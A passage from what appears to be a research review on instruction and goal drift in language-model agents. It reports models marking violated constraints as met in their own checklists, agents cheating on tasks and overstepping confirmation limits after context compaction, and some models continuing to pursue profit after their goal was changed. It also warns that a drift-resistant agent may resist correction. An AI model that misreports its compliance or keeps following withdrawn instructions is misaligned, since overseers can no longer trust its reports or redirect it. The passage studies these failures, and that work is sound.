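The models restated the constraints with an average accuracy of 97 percent, but many of their proposals no longer met those constraints. Kruthof calls the share of runs with a correct restatement and a non-compliant proposal the knows-but-violates rate. It ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1 to 98.7 percent with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The rates depend so much on the judge because most of these proposals stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. Human raters who did not know which condition a proposal came from found an outright violation in 7.7 percent of single-turn proposals and 36.6 percent of those written under pressure, so the judges alone do not explain the effect of pressure.

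The models' own checks did not help detect departures from constraints. When the final checklist included a constraint that the model had departed from, the model marked it as met in 223 of 229 cases and never as unmet.

Kruthof also had Opus score each turn for two models. The table gives the share of proposals made under pressure that failed at least one constraint.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
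|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.1% | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

On the 0-to-4 adherence scale, Flash-Lite's score fell by 0.39 points between turns 1 and 2 and by only 0.05 over the next three turns. A steady decline of the same total size would have been about 0.11 points per turn. Neither model's score dropped under the neutral prompts, which added just as many turns.

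This pattern doesn't fit forgetting. If growing distance from the brief caused the violations, they should accumulate gradually and also appear when the user only writes "Continue." The longest conversation filled 6.3 percent of the model's context window, and the model could restate the constraints at every turn. A more plausible explanation is that the first request for changes overrode the brief. Kruthof leaves open whether the model was weighing two instructions, pleasing the user or trying to impress.

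However, six turns are too few to rule out slow fading over hundreds of steps, and only one of the two models showed the step. Also, 42 percent of Flash-Lite's proposals already failed at turn 1, which drift can't explain.

Arike and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because the agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal. But they asked the agents which goal they were following, whereas Kruthof asked for the original constraints. An agent could state the original constraints correctly while pursuing something else, so researchers should ask both questions.

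### The retention ratio

A drift score needs a standard of correct behaviour. The retention ratio needs only two groups of runs that begin differently. It divides the difference between the groups at a later step by the difference at first:

$$R_t = \frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_{t_0}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the difference is undiminished, 0 means it has gone, and a negative value means it has reversed.

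Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, used it to measure how long a personal disclosure affects a chatbot. In one group, a simulated user's messages grew more personal over seven turns, from public facts to an emotional vulnerability, and then returned to public facts for four turns. In the other group, the user shared only public facts. Other models scored the replies on 26 behaviours, such as whether the chatbot accepted the user's framing of a problem. At turn 7, the groups differed significantly in 38 combinations of model and behaviour, and 30 of these differences were still detectable at turn 11. The median retention ratio was 0.58.

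To compare models, they fitted a straight line to the differences. The turn-11 differences below follow from those fits.

| Model | Difference at turn 7 | Difference at turn 11 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.126 | 0.066 | 52% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.093 | 0.056 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.099 | 0.076 | 78% |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept a smaller share of its original difference than Gemma-3 did, but its difference at turn 11 was still larger because it started higher. A report that gives a retention ratio should therefore also give the original difference. If that difference is small and uncertain, the ratio can take almost any value.

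Effects chosen because they are large at turn 7 are likely to shrink afterwards by chance alone. Kwok and colleagues checked for this by choosing the effects using half of the simulated users and measuring their decline in the other half. The effects declined in all 100 such estimates, at about the same rate as in the original analysis.

Turn 8 would be a better starting point than turn 7. At turn 7, one user is describing a vulnerability and the other a public fact, so the difference between the replies includes the chatbot's response to the current message. Some of that difference should disappear at turn 8, when both users are sharing public facts, even if the chatbot's memory of the disclosure doesn't fade at all. The later replies also follow different conversations, so the ratio combines the disclosure's direct influence with its influence through the intervening text.

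Four turns are too few to extrapolate from. On the fitted line, Phi-4's difference would reach zero about six turns after the disclosure, while an exponential with the same drop would still leave 23 percent of it at that point.

Another approach is to count how many turns a model lasts before it fails repeatedly. In *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user kept adding, changing and removing requirements until the model failed three turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them, compared with 16.4 and 11.4 for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

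GPT-5 succeeded on 73 percent of turns overall, but on only about 29 percent of turns that followed a failure. If turns were independent, the overall rate would give about 68 turns before three consecutive failures. The clustering of failures could come from a hard requirement that stays in force or from the failed reply that remains in the context. The number of turns a model lasts therefore doesn't measure how long one instruction influences it.

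### A protocol with two starting goals

Nobody appears to have separated direct influence, text-carried influence and competing influence in a single agent. The following design could do so. The agent and all the numbers are invented.

The agent orders supplies for a company. It places 200 orders, which produce about 100,000 tokens of messages and records, including occasional complaints from colleagues about late deliveries. For every order, one supplier is cheaper and another is faster. Half of the runs start with the goal "keep costs low" and half with "keep deliveries fast", and the rest of the system prompt is identical. At order $t$, the effect of the goal is

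$$E(t) = p_t(\text{cheap} \mid \text{low-cost goal}) - p_t(\text{cheap} \mid \text{fast goal})$$

where $p_t$ is the chance that the agent chooses the cheaper supplier. The goals disagree on every order, so an effect of zero can't mean that the goal was irrelevant. The experiment has five parts:

1. Free runs. Run the agent 100 times with each goal and compute $E(t)$. Comparing two groups with the same goal shows how much difference arises by chance.
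2. Replays. Take a recorded history up to order $t$, place it after each of the two goals, and sample the next choice. Use histories from both kinds of run.
3. Filler. Put 100,000 tokens between the goal and a single order. One version contains only neutral stock lists and delivery notes, and the other also contains the complaints. Neither includes past orders that the agent could imitate.
4. Restatement. Repeat the replays with the goal stated again just before the order. As a control, repeat an unrelated line of the system prompt instead.
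5. Summary. Replace the original goal and the history with a summary that lists the past orders and complaints. One version of the summary includes the goal and the other omits it.

The replays split the effect in the free runs into direct and text-carried parts. Suppose the chances of choosing the cheaper supplier at order 200 are:

| | History from a low-cost run | History from a fast-delivery run |
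|---|---|---|
| Low-cost goal | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Fast goal | 0.85 | 0.09 |

In the free runs, each goal comes with its own history, so the total effect is 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86. Changing only the goal accounts for 0.10 of this, and changing only the history accounts for 0.76. If the direct effect differs between the two columns, researchers can average the two values and do the same for the effects in the two rows. The two averages still add up to the total.

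The next table shows $E$ for three agents, one for each explanation. The agent in the middle column is the one above.

| Condition | Lost direct influence | Text-carried persistence | Competing influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free runs, first order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Free runs, order 200 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Replays at order 200 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Neutral filler | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
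| Filler with complaints | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Replays with the goal restated | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Summary with the goal | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Summary without the goal | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

In the first column, the goal has lost its direct influence. Its effect is small whenever the goal is 100,000 tokens back, even when the text in between is neutral, and returns when the goal is close again.

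The second agent's goal has little effect once the record of past orders is fixed, even though a retention ratio of 0.96 makes the agent look completely stable. A summary that omits the goal still preserves most of the difference, because the list of orders shows which supplier to choose. Such an agent would be vulnerable to a bad precedent or to a takeover like the one Menon and colleagues staged. Qwen3-235B's results would fit this pattern, but nobody has run the replays that could confirm it.

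In the third column, 100,000 tokens of neutral text hardly weaken the goal, but complaints do weaken it. Restating the goal helps only partly. A summary that includes the goal doesn't help much either, because it also includes the complaints.

Lost influence and competing influence can both make the difference between the two rates small, so researchers should report both rates as well as the difference. With neutral filler, the third agent might choose the cheaper supplier with probability 0.93 under one goal and 0.07 under the other, or about 2.6 and −2.6 in log-odds. If the complaints lower both log-odds by 3.4, the probabilities become 0.31 and 0.002. The difference in probability falls from 0.86 to 0.31, but the difference in log-odds is still 5.2. When direct influence is lost, the two probabilities move toward each other instead, for example to 0.57 and 0.43.

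With 100 runs per goal, the standard error of each difference can be as high as 0.07, so a gap like the one between 0.12 and 0.15 is too small to interpret. Averaging over the last 20 orders reduces this error less than it seems to, because orders within a run are similar.

The replays have two weaknesses. An agent given a fast-delivery goal would rarely place 199 cheap orders itself, and it may respond to the mismatch as if its goal had changed. The history may also include notes that restate the goal, such as "the cheaper supplier fits my brief". Researchers could run the replays with and without such notes to see how much of the text-carried influence comes from them.

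### Restating the goal

Kruthof had models revisit the brief after turns 2 and 4, under the same pressure as before. The table gives the knows-but-violates rates. GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet, and Opus judged the other models.

| Model | Pressure only | With the brief revisited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
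| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |

Llama and Flash-Lite responded only weakly to reminders. This is more evidence against forgetting, because a reminder should restore compliance with a forgotten rule. Qwen3's improvement is harder to interpret, because restating a goal can restore its lost influence but also puts a new instruction in a prominent place, where it can outweigh a competing request.

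*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models diverged from goal-consistent behaviour over a conversation. The divergence levelled off by itself, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced it here too. A half-life has no clear meaning for a curve that drops early and then stays flat, so levelling off affects which summary number to choose.

### Summarising the history

Agents on long tasks routinely compact their context, which puts them in the summary condition. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that they may do so even before the window is full, to avoid the performance loss that comes with long contexts. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between compaction deleting a rule and a long context diluting a rule that is still there. Its remedy is to pin constraints so that compaction can't remove them.

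*The Missing Boundary* (2026) comes closest to the summary condition above. It compared the full context, a summary that kept the constraints and a summary that omitted them, with 100 runs each, and measured how often agents lost control. Loss of control here concerns limits such as the scope of a task and actions that need confirmation. The rate was zero with the full context and with the summary that kept the constraints, but rose substantially with the summary that omitted them. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent.

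Summaries often lose the rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of three categories of rules each time it compacted its context, and all three in 80 percent of cases. In real coding sessions with users, about 81 percent of the users' constraints survived a compaction. If each compaction independently kept 81 percent, 35 percent would remain after five. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description of the product from the files it has written, but those files may not show what it was told not to do.

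In the same experiments, though, agents began to cheat on their tasks before the first compaction, when the rules against cheating were still in the context, so lost rules can't explain every violation.

*KVMem* (2026) points out a more basic limit. Two different histories can produce the same summary, after which the model can't tell them apart. Researchers using the protocol can check for this before running the agent by comparing the summaries from the low-cost and fast-delivery runs. If the summaries are identical, the original goal can't affect behaviour from then on, whatever the model.

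Keeping the goal in the summary may not be enough either. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, where the goal is absent from later contexts, from binding drift, where the goal is present but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns. For example, a summary might keep the rule "never delete the backups" and a list of folders but omit which folder holds the backups, and restating the rule would not restore that information.

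### When long reach does harm

A retention ratio close to 1 is desirable only if the instruction is still valid. Menon and colleagues tested what happens when the instruction changes. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal and ran the same model for ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet consistently kept pursuing profit. The old goal was no longer in the system prompt, so it could affect their decisions only through the record of earlier decisions and the portfolio.

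Users also change their minds openly, which leaves both the old and the new requirements in the context. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared such conversations with controls that had the same number of turns, in which the user stated the final requirements at the start and then only confirmed them. On most types of task, Qwen3.5-122B did nearly as well in the controls as when it received everything in one message, but clearly worse when the requirements had changed. So the outdated requirements, rather than the length of the conversation, caused most of the drop in performance.

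Sometimes it isn't clear whether an early influence should last. In one of Kwok and colleagues' conversations, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then talked only about practical matters. Four turns later, the user mentioned having to find a project rubric, and the model advised them to stop if the search started another panic attack. Some users would find this considerate and others intrusive, but the retention ratio would be the same in both cases.

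Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists all drift may also resist correction, and that if it has a harmful goal, it will pursue that goal more reliably.

A useful protocol therefore also measures what remains of a withdrawn instruction. In the example with the two suppliers, the user could replace the low-cost goal with the fast-delivery goal at order 100. The residual influence of the old goal at a later order is then

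$$\text{residual} = \frac{p(\text{cheap} \mid \text{low-cost, then fast}) - p(\text{cheap} \mid \text{fast throughout})}{p(\text{cheap} \mid \text{low-cost throughout}) - p(\text{cheap} \mid \text{fast throughout})}$$

If the three chances, in the order they first appear, are 0.23, 0.05 and 0.95, the residual is (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.18/0.90 = 0.20. An agent with a retention ratio of 0.95 and a residual of 0.02 keeps valid instructions and drops withdrawn ones. If the ratio is 0.95 and the residual is 0.90, the agent keeps both kinds of instruction. If they are 0.10 and 0.05, it follows little except recent text.
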